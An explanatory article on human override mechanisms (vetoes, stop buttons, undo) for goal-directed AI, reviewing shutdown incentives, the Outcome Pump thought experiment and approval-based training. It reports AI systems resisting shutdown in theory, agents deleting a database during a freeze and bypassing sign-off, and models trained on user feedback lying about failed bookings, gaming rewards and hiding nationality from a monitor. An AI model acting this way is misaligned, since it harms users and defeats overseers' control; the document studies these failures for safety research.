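# Human veto and override mechanisms for goal-directed AI systems

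## What an override is and why a goal-directed system might need one

An override mechanism is any arrangement that lets a human cancel, stop or reverse what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Similar controls include the approval screen that appears before a program spends money, the red button on a factory robot and the undo command in a text editor. With ordinary machinery, the problem is mostly making the override reliable. Software that pursues goals adds a difficulty, because a human's use of the override can decide whether the system reaches its goal, and the system may be able to influence that use. This difficulty matters more in practice as people hand work to AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy and takes actions toward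 goals that a user has specified.

### Choosing by expected results

A goal-directed system chooses among its available actions by their expected results. In the standard mathematical model, a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is given an action, and the system takes whichever action has the highest average. For an action a with two possible outcomes, o₁ and o₂:

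EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose a robot has to bring coffee from a kitchen two floors down. Delivering the coffee has utility 10, and failing to deliver it has utility 0. The robot estimates a 0.9 chance of success by the lift and 0.7 by the stairs.

EU(lift) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

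EU(stairs) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

So the robot takes the lift. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling both utilities or adding 5 to each doesn't change the choice. Anything missing from the sum has no influence. If a woman in a wheelchair is waiting for the same lift, the robot still takes it, because neither outcome includes her.

Few systems in use contain an explicitly written utility function, and experiments have to test how closely a language model behaves as if it were maximising one. Modelling a system as a utility maximiser is still useful because it lets researchers calculate the consequences of a goal, including those its designers never thought of.

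### Stated goals and wanted results

People leave things out when they state goals. Someone who asks a machine for coffee also wants it to let a woman in a wheelchair reach her floor, but does not think to say so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his case for concern about AI on this gap. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he describes the "standard model" of AI as a machine optimising a fixed objective that humans specify, and argues that humans cannot specify it completely and correctly.

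In 2002 Bird and Layzell used genetic algorithms, a search method that imitates evolution, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the solutions used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby personal computers. This small engineering case shows the gap between the task as written, which the solution satisfied, and what someone asking for an oscillator has in mind.

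In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrate an extreme gap between a stated goal and the intended one with a "Golem Genie", an imaginary being of enormous power that follows its instructions literally. If its goal were to minimise human suffering, it would look for a way to kill everyone painlessly, since human suffering would end with them. Given the goal of satisfying human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which is easier than creating a world that suits their current desires. The examples assume powers that no present system has, but even without those powers, getting better at reaching a goal does not bring the goal any closer to what the speaker meant.

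The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds this incoherent because, he argues, a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell accepts that the machine may well understand, but replies that harms people left out of the objective carry no weight in its calculation, however accurately it predicts them. Soares and colleagues add that a system that maximises one utility function will still rate its options by that function after learning that its programmers meant another. The reply is sound for an expected-utility maximiser with a fixed objective, but it leaves open whether engineers could build a different kind of system.

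### Turing, Wiener and Minsky

If goals are hard to state, the obvious remedy is to watch the machine and switch it off when it goes wrong. Turing (1951) mentioned this remedy in passing in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC Third Programme. He thought that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

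Readers disagree over how seriously Turing meant the passage. Russell quotes it and remarks that Turing did not put much faith in the switch. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents it as mockery of alarmist newspapers, because Turing cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* and said that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. But the long extracts in Gonçalves (2023), *Irony with a Point*, place the *Erewhon* reference in a different talk of 1951, and a few lines after mentioning the pig and the rat, Turing called the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote". Gonçalves thinks Turing was being ironic but had a serious point. The passage is limited evidence for the history of overrides, because Turing did not claim in it that a machine would resist the switch.

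Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that switching off could fail. He observed that people steer by feedback: they act, see what happens and correct. Being able to change the machine's course is therefore not enough, because people also need information to know when to do it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

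In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This could happen even if the machine never resisted and its off switch worked perfectly, because the owner has no reason to use the switch until the money is gone. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

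In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Marvin Minsky (1984) warned that people who let a servant choose how to carry out their wishes risk accidents, whether or not they programmed the servant. The risk grows with the range of methods they allow, and they may discover that the servant misread their goals only when it is "too late to turn back". Minsky also doubted that people have clear wishes. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie would be tempted to use the first to ask what they want most. This matters for overrides because a person unsure of what she wants will also be unsure when to stop the system.

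Wiener and Minsky both cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. He tries to undo this with his second wish by asking for his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his third wish to send it away.

### Before, during and after

An override can act before the system does, while it is acting, or afterwards, and each kind makes different demands on the human. A veto is a human refusal that blocks a plan or outcome before it happens. A stop button is any signal, physical or not, meant to make a running system stop acting. An undo reverses what the system has already done. Wang and colleagues divide the controls that users of agents need along the same lines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) combines several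 of these controls under "interruptibility", the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions.

| Override | What the human must know | What the human must be able to do | What the human needs time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto (before) | What the plan is and what it would probably lead to | Refuse, in a way that binds the system | Reading and judging the plan before it starts |
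| Stop button (during) | What the system is doing, and that carrying on is worse than halting | Send a signal that reaches every running part | Noticing, deciding and pressing before the damage is done |
| Undo (after) | What the system changed, and how things stood before | Restore the earlier state or make good the loss | Finding and repairing the damage before it spreads |

Some designs don't fit neatly into one row of the table. An abort ends a plan in a way that leaves little lasting effect from the steps already taken, so a surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation has stopped but not aborted. The regret button on the Outcome Pump, an imaginary wish-granting machine, works more like a veto than the undo it resembles. A user would press it when unhappy with an outcome, but the machine is supposed to avoid every future in which the user presses it.

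Two 2025 incidents collected by Wang and colleagues show how a formal veto can fail to stop an agent. A coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterward. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. Neither account gives any sign that the agent was protecting itself from interruption. The freeze was an instruction that the agent could break, and the sign-off requirement did not bind an agent with elevated access.

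Across 695 such incidents, Wang and colleagues found that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended critically on how the agent was deployed, not only on the underlying model. Because the incidents come from two public repositories of reported failures and controversies, researchers can use them to study how overrides fail but not to estimate how often they work.

An override can also fail because of the human overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things an overseer needs: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The kind of power needed depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that rates university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the rating. A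 broken stop button gives only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Self-control matters because a normal person's mind will wander in a job like watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where almost nothing ever happens.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a human with a stop button as vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, her expected utility is lower if the system continues than if it shuts down. Someone who presses the button every time meets this definition but never gets any work out of the system. Better information about what the system will do lets her stay vigilant with fewer stops.

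### How an incentive can defeat an override

Wiener's factory owner failed to stop a machine that had no incentive to resist, but Russell's coffee robot shows how a goal can create that incentive. An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it helps to achieve a separate goal. A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee, if it is intelligent enough to understand its situation, can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has an instrumental incentive to disable its off-switch.

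In the earlier example, suppose the 0.1 chance of failure by the lift is entirely the chance that somebody switches the robot off. If the robot can disable the switch without losing any utility, doing so raises its expected utility from 9 to 10, so its incentive to disable the switch is 1 unit of utility.

The coffee calculation doesn't rely on instinct or psychology, which are the targets of two objections to worries of this sort. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has replied that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that such fears project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The calculation does require that the robot can represent the switch and act on it, and that the gain from interfering outweighs any loss. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make simple,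 less powerful agents shut down at the press of a button. Russell's claim covers "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer stresses the qualifier, since a machine whose goal is to be off has no such reason to guard its switch.

A system with an incentive to avoid shutdown may prevent the human from using the override. It could block the button or influence the person. Carey and Everitt imagine a highly competent chatbot that aims to maximise the time a user spends with it, and so steers the conversation to keep the user from ever asking it to stop. More subtly, a system could make itself indispensable, so that switching it off would do serious harm and even a vigilant human would have no reason to press the button.

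If designers try to remove the resistance by giving shutdown a high utility, the system may provoke the override instead. If shutdown is worth 20 to the coffee robot and coffee only 10, the robot does better by getting someone to switch it off. Soares and colleagues point out that if such a system cannot press its own shutdown button, it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

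The system may also let the human press the shutdown button but make the press ineffective. It could disable the code that carries out the shutdown or, like Carey and Everitt's chatbot, open a new window and carry on talking. It could also build a successor, meaning a program, machine or copy that may keep acting after the original stops. Soares and colleagues therefore also require any successor to obey the same shutdown command. This requirement is part of their formal treatment of the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful system that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the order.

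## The regret button on a wish-granting machine

The regret button comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagined a wish-granting machine called the Outcome Pump, whose regret button fails when the user needs it. The failure is easy to calculate, and milder forms of it have since appeared in language models trained on users' ratings.

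### The Outcome Pump

The Pump is a mindless device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user sets it to keep resetting until a coin lands heads and then tosses the coin, the user will see heads. The Pump can't break the laws of physics, and if someone asks for something too improbable, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. If he sets a 99% chance of a reset when a fair coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, he keeps 1% of heads and 99% of tails, so the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get as much of something as possible, he can make resets less likely as the amount rises, without knowing what the maximum is.

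In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his mother is inside a burning building. The Pump doesn't understand English, so he holds up a photograph of her, the scanners pick out her body, and he makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body into the air, quickly carrying it away from the centre.

The Pump, a wish-granting machine, has an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Every wish automatically carries a reset probability of nearly 1 for futures in which the user presses the button, so the Pump should be extremely unlikely to do anything that would upset him that much. He can't remember ever pressing it. When he starts to reach for it, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes him before he can press it.

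It should not have reassured him that he couldn't remember ever pressing the button. That would be true if the Pump had only ever done what he liked, but also if it had done harm he never found out about.

Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much a wish leaves out. If the user forbids explosions, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could keep adding exceptions indefinitely, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. In a May 2024 note, he added that the example is not about an AI and that he was not using it to claim that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand human values. The regret button seems to let the user apply his whole judgement of the result without listing every exception, but the Pump registers only whether he pressed it.

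### What the button selects for

The Pump keeps futures in which nobody presses the regret button, in proportion to their original probability. But the user can regret an outcome without pressing the button. A future in which he is horrified and can't reach it meets the condition just as well as one in which he is delighted.

For example, suppose the wish is only that the mother leaves the building, and she can leave it in just three ways. In this invented case, a good rescue has probability 0.000001 before the wish, an explosion that the user regrets and reports has probability 0.001, and an explosion that also disables him has probability 0.00001. Once the wish is in force, the probability of each outcome the Pump still allows is its original probability divided by the total for all the allowed outcomes.

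| Outcome | Probability before the wish | Share without the button | Share with presses almost ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rescue | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Explosion, user presses | 0.001 | 98.9% | close to 0% |
| Explosion, user disabled | 0.00001 | 1% | 91% |

The button raises the mother's chance of a good rescue about 92-fold, but it raises the user's chance of being under the beam by the same factor. This is because removing the explosion he would have reported makes both the good rescue and the disabling explosion more likely. An even larger penalty for pressing the button can't raise the chance of a good rescue above 9%, since almost no futures in which he presses it are left to remove.

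The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, with "not pressed" as the evidence:

odds of good over bad with the button = odds without it × P(not pressed | good) / P(not pressed | bad)

In the example, the odds of a good rescue without the button are 1 to 1,010. The user never presses the button after a good rescue, so the top of the fraction is 1. The user fails to press it for only 10 of the 1,010 parts that are bad outcomes, so the bottom is 1/101. The button therefore multiplies the odds by 101, which brings them to 1 to 10. A nervous user who also presses it during half of all good rescues would halve that factor.

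How badly this turns out depends on the starting probabilities. If a fire engine were already on its way and a good rescue had probability 0.001, the same button would raise that probability to 99%. The falling beam is a danger mainly when a good outcome is less likely than a freak accident to the user. In Yudkowsky's version, the wish makes matters worse because it rewards distance, and an explosion produces more distance than a fireman does.

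The Pump doesn't have to target the user to stop him from pressing the regret button. Russell's coffee robot would disable its off switch because it could reason that doing so was to its advantage. The Pump does no reasoning, but the user still can't press the button, because the futures in which he could have are gone.

### Regret without a press

Death and injury are the most violent things that can keep a user from pressing the button when they regret an outcome, but there are others. The obvious fix, a rule that also resets any future in which the user is physically harmed, therefore covers only some of the cases.

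| Why nobody presses | What it could look like at the fire | Does a rule against harming the user exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | The beam kills him | Yes |
| Incapacity | The blast injures his hands, or knocks the Pump out of his reach | Only the injury |
| Ignorance | His mother dies on the far side of the building and no one tells him | No |
| Deception | A neighbour assures him that she is safe | No |
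| Altered wishes | Something changes his brain so that he is glad she is dead | Only if the rule covers his mind as well as his body |
| Too little time | She dies of smoke damage after the Pump has stopped checking the button | No |

The patch is still worth having. Suppose the example also includes a probability of 0.000003 that the mother dies while the user, unhurt, believes she is safe. With the button alone, the probability of the good rescue is now about 7%. Adding the rule against harm removes the disabling explosion and raises that probability to 25%. The other 75% is the probability that he is unhurt and misinformed. The benefit of any such patch depends on how much unreported harm it leaves, which the user would struggle to estimate.

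Readers of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* proposed other patches in the comments. In the most interesting one, the button starts out pressed and stays pressed until a satisfied user enters a long password. This counts against any outcome in which the user dies, is incapacitated or loses the Pump, because he would not enter the password. Its proposer conceded that the Pump might rewire the user's brain so that he hated his mother, but thought this far less likely than a proper rescue.

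That seems right about brains, but a satisfied user may still be poorly informed. A man who sees his mother carried out alive may enter the password an hour before she dies. Requiring active approval also makes acceptable futures rarer, and the machine breaks down when a wish is too improbable. If only the good rescue qualifies, and its probability is one in a million, a breakdown with a probability of one in 100,000 is ten times as likely.

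Another reader wanted a signed statement that the outcome was good enough, and was told, "Genie takes over your body." A third suggested choosing any path that ends with the user thanking the genie "without coercion". The objection was that someone would have to define coercion, and that a ban on tampering with the brain except through the senses would still let the genie use a powerful argument that the user doesn't really want his mother to live. Any penalty on manipulation would likewise require a definition of manipulation. Someone also jokingly asked for a regret button for the regret button, and so on without end, but a user trapped under a beam could not press any of them.

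### A button that rolls time back

Intelligence Explosion's *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a later retelling, changes the button so that a press rolls back time and lets the user try again, rather than being something the Pump steers away from. After the explosion, the user asks for his mother to leave the building without it blowing up, and she falls from the window. A dozen presses later, he asks for her to be sitting comfortably in the chair beside him within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. Thirteen firemen rush in. One brings her out unharmed, and the other twelve are killed or crippled.

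This version fixes a good deal, because the user sees each failure, its victims are alive again after he presses the button, and he can use what he learned to reword the wish. He has to reword it, because if he only repeated the original wish, each explosion he reported would lead to another run until he reached an outcome he didn't report. In the numerical example, this would take about 92 runs on average and end with the good rescue 9% of the time and the disabling explosion 91% of the time. The first button gives the same odds, because it also discards every future in which it is pressed and runs time again, and the only difference is that the user now lives through the discarded runs.

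He also has to find a better wording quickly, because each run with the original wish carries a 1% chance of the explosion that disables him, and a dozen such runs carry a combined chance of about 11%. A rollback also doesn't help with harm he fails to notice. He can see the dead firemen and press again, but according to the retelling, he can't work through millions of possible outcomes to find the ones he minds. He recognises what he doesn't want only when he sees it or happens to imagine it.

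### Models trained on user feedback

Training on users' ratings applies a similar filter to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers make a model more likely to give responses that earn a high reward, and the reward can come from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A complaint button can therefore make an assistant less honest if users press it more often when the assistant tells the truth than when it lies. In a simplified example, an assistant fails to book a flight and admits it 90% of the time. Suppose 80% of users complain when it admits the failure and 10% complain when it falsely reports success. If the developers keep only the conversations without complaints and train the model to imitate them, each round multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. After three rounds, the assistant admits the failure only 9% of the time.

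Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one task, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it questioned whether the trip was a good idea or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. These responses all reduced complaints without getting the user a ticket.

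In a therapy-style task, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no change from the original model.

Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The user of the Pump ran into the same problem when he forbade explosions. The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, so the results are good evidence of how training on such ratings affects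 a model but weak evidence of how often real people give them.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate complaints with later regret, using a shopping chatbot that could see product details the customer couldn't. One version was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Language models supplied the ratings in training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

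| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the item | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A regret button at the end of the chat could hardly have distinguished the two versions of the chatbot. In one example, the version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required, when neither did. The experiments therefore support asking later as a patch, at least where the outcome is as easy to check as a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

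Companies have met this problem in their products. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had been flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said the new signal was often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is a good reason to pay attention when users press the button, but not a reason to think that all went well when nobody pressed it.

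Meta tried training on approval, much as the password patch would require. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded a model for responses likely to receive a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. Giving this reward more weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% in a live test, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When they weighted the reward too heavily, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in production, found a similar bias in thumbs-up data, because users tend to give approval at the end of a conversation, along with thanks and good wishes. The chatbots' developers stopped training directly on such signals and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

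A model can also learn to prevent its failures from being counted. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training process used to discard any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor responded to the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and to the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was editing less.

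Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in simulated tests, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. Their figures give this some support. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, which could mean fewer faults or just fewer complaints about the same faults. But the share of edits that stayed in the users' code also rose by 2.28%, which is harder to explain by users complaining less. Programmers can usually run the code to see whether it works, while people who ask a chatbot about their relationships or their suspicions often have no such check.

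*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations of this more personal kind with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Across more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. This evidence is observational and does not establish that training on ratings caused Claude's behaviour in these conversations. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, selecting responses with one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which score responses for use in training, did not change the rate of such behaviour much.

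Ratings fell well below average when users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later recognised this as a mistake, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when users adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated. Some of these users filed documents, ended relationships or moved house as a result, and most of them expressed no regret, because they still held the beliefs.

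## Vetoing a plan before it is carried out

Under a veto, the system describes its plan or forecasts the result, and a judge approves or rejects it. If she approves, the system carries out the plan. If she rejects it, the system drops the plan or proposes another. The user of the regret button could be lying under a beam when he needed it, whereas the judge answers before the plan begins. But she can judge only what she is shown, so a veto fails if the description or forecast leaves out the harm or if she overlooks it. It also fails if the system can act without her approval, as the coding agent did when it deleted a database during a freeze on changes.

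### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered a veto over the whole human future. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals, and act where those wishes agree. Such an AI might work as designed and still harm people, so one safeguard would be a "Last Judge", whom the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Before they set the AI irrevocably in motion, the judge would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to approve it or 0 to veto it.

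The judge can only approve or veto the plan, because a judge who could ask for changes would be shaping everyone's future to her own taste. Yudkowsky's rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." One later version of the scheme puts the judge in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0, so that nothing else she has seen can reach the programmers.

Programmers could still steer the future by rejecting one outcome after another until they got one they liked. Yudkowsky therefore allowed them about three tries. A free choice among n options carries log₂ n bits of information, so three tries give the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and sixteen would give them 4. He thought a team whose first try failed should rethink its whole strategy before trying again.

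Yudkowsky also saw that a judge might refuse a good outcome. Even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage in the America of 2000, and he expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. A judge who refuses half of all good futures has a one in eight chance of refusing three in a row. He left open whether the scheme needed a Last Judge.

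Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that adding a judge that can veto the AI's plan doesn't make it less urgent to work out which goal to give the AI. In the version he discusses, the judge is a computed guess at what some person would think if they knew more. A bug could keep this judge from ever vetoing a plan. Reckless people who are sure of their goal could remove it. Careful people might also disable it if, after several vetoes, they decided it must be faulty, especially if a rival team was about to launch something worse.

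His subtler case is a mistake that affects both the goal and the judge. Suppose the programmers misunderstand what a human mind is, so the computation meant to produce a wiser Steve starts from something that isn't quite Steve. The resulting mind knows that it didn't come from a human, feels uneasy about blocking a human project and approves it. The real Steve would approve it too, because he never saw the flaw. The AI has no reason to object, since the flawed definitions determine its goal.

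The best reply, which Cederborg largely accepts, is that a judge can still be useful even though these cases show she can fail. He compares the check to a seatbelt, which is dangerous to a driver who thinks it protects against everything but may well help a sane one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the goal is bad, and the judge catches half of all bad outcomes. She cuts the risk to 5%. But if her presence reassures the team into launching with a 20% chance of a bad goal, the risk is back at 10%.

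### What search does to a veto

Now suppose that a judge wrongly passes 1% of bad plans, and that the system may submit another plan after each refusal. If her mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n bad plans gets through is:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of bad plans, and the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 63% after 100 bad plans and 99% after 500. Even a system that isn't hostile could get a bad plan approved this way by submitting another plan after each refusal. Many agents already do something similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request.

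A judge's veto is more reliable when more of the submitted plans are good, because the search stops at the first plan she approves. If she approves every good plan and about 1% of bad ones, and half the plans are good, the first plan she approves is bad about 1% of the time. If only one plan in 100 is good, it is bad about half the time. Her veto is therefore a good check on a system that mostly proposes good plans, but it is a poor way to get good plans from a system that rarely proposes them.

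Limiting submissions also helps. With Yudkowsky's three tries, the chance that a bad plan gets through is 3%, and with sixteen it is 15%. But these figures assume that the system doesn't know which plans the judge will pass. A system that optimises for approval tests its plans on a model of the judge before submitting any. Out of 500 bad plans, about five would get past the judge, and if the system can tell which five, it needs only one submission. Even a rough model makes a bad plan more likely to pass. The last column of the table assumes that one in five of the bad plans the system selects gets through.

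| Bad plans submitted | Chance that one passes if the system submits blindly | Chance that one passes if it selects plans with a rough model of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 49% |
| 16 | 15% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 99% | almost 100% |

A system could come to optimise for approval because it needs approval to reach its goal, or because its developers trained it on approval, as with chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings. It would then have a reason to make its description of the plan more appealing, as well as to improve the plan itself.

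Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each pass 1% of bad plans, independently, and either can block a plan, one bad plan in 10,000 gets past both, and 500 blind submissions have a 5% chance of getting at least one through. But if half of those mistakes are ones any judge would make, at least 0.5% of bad plans get through however many judges there are, and the chance over 500 submissions rises to 92%. Extra judges also block more good plans. Ten judges who each wrongly refuse 5% of good plans, independently, will together block 40% of them.

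Yudkowsky later looked favourably on a single veto held jointly by the donors to his research institute, weighted by the share of their income that they gave. The AI would work out the donors' joint considered view, which could be used only once, to reject the whole process, and for nothing else. He added that the process would need a further amendment to keep it from aiming for an outcome just good enough to escape the veto.

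### Approval as the only aim

An agent has an incentive to get a bad plan past a judge when it wants her approval only as a means to some other goal. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed" agents, which have no such goal. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer, whom Christiano calls Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

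The agent's choice depends on how Hugh gives his ratings. In Christiano's example, the agent can drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If Hugh instead rates the consequences, giving 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

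According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an approval-directed agent should accept correction almost by default. An agent built to learn as much as possible about its user's wishes might consider taking the user's brain apart to read them. An approval-directed agent would reject this because it could easily predict that the user would object. The same reasoning should keep it from disabling a stop button. Christiano also expected mistakes in the set-up to have mild effects. If Hugh, the person rating the agent's actions, was apathetic and rated them carelessly, the agent would be careless too, but it wouldn't work against him.

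Critics reply that a strong enough search for high ratings will find options that cause Hugh to rate them wrongly. If he rates descriptions of long sequences of actions, the highest-rated description may be one that brainwashes him as he reads it. Defenders propose that he rate single actions instead, with AI assistance to keep him more capable than the process that generates the options. This makes manipulation harder, but a single action can still mislead him.

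The agent can't do better than its human overseer can recognise. Christiano has described an AI that supports its design for a particle accelerator with an argument that nobody can follow. People must either sign off on the design without understanding it or give up anything the AI could do that is beyond their understanding.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned approval into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, because an overseer may see nothing wrong with any of the steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning lies in what each action aᵢ has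 to maximise:

Ordinary training: r(aᵢ) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: rᴵ(aᵢ) + rᴬ(aᵢ)

Here r and rᴵ are the immediate reward for the action, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

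In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded the tests for being correct but ignored how much of the task they covered. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 1, and that the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so it pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA rewards the first step only for the tests themselves, which earn 1 either way, so it gives no such push. The actual results fit this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and passed them, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

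In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, without triggering a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

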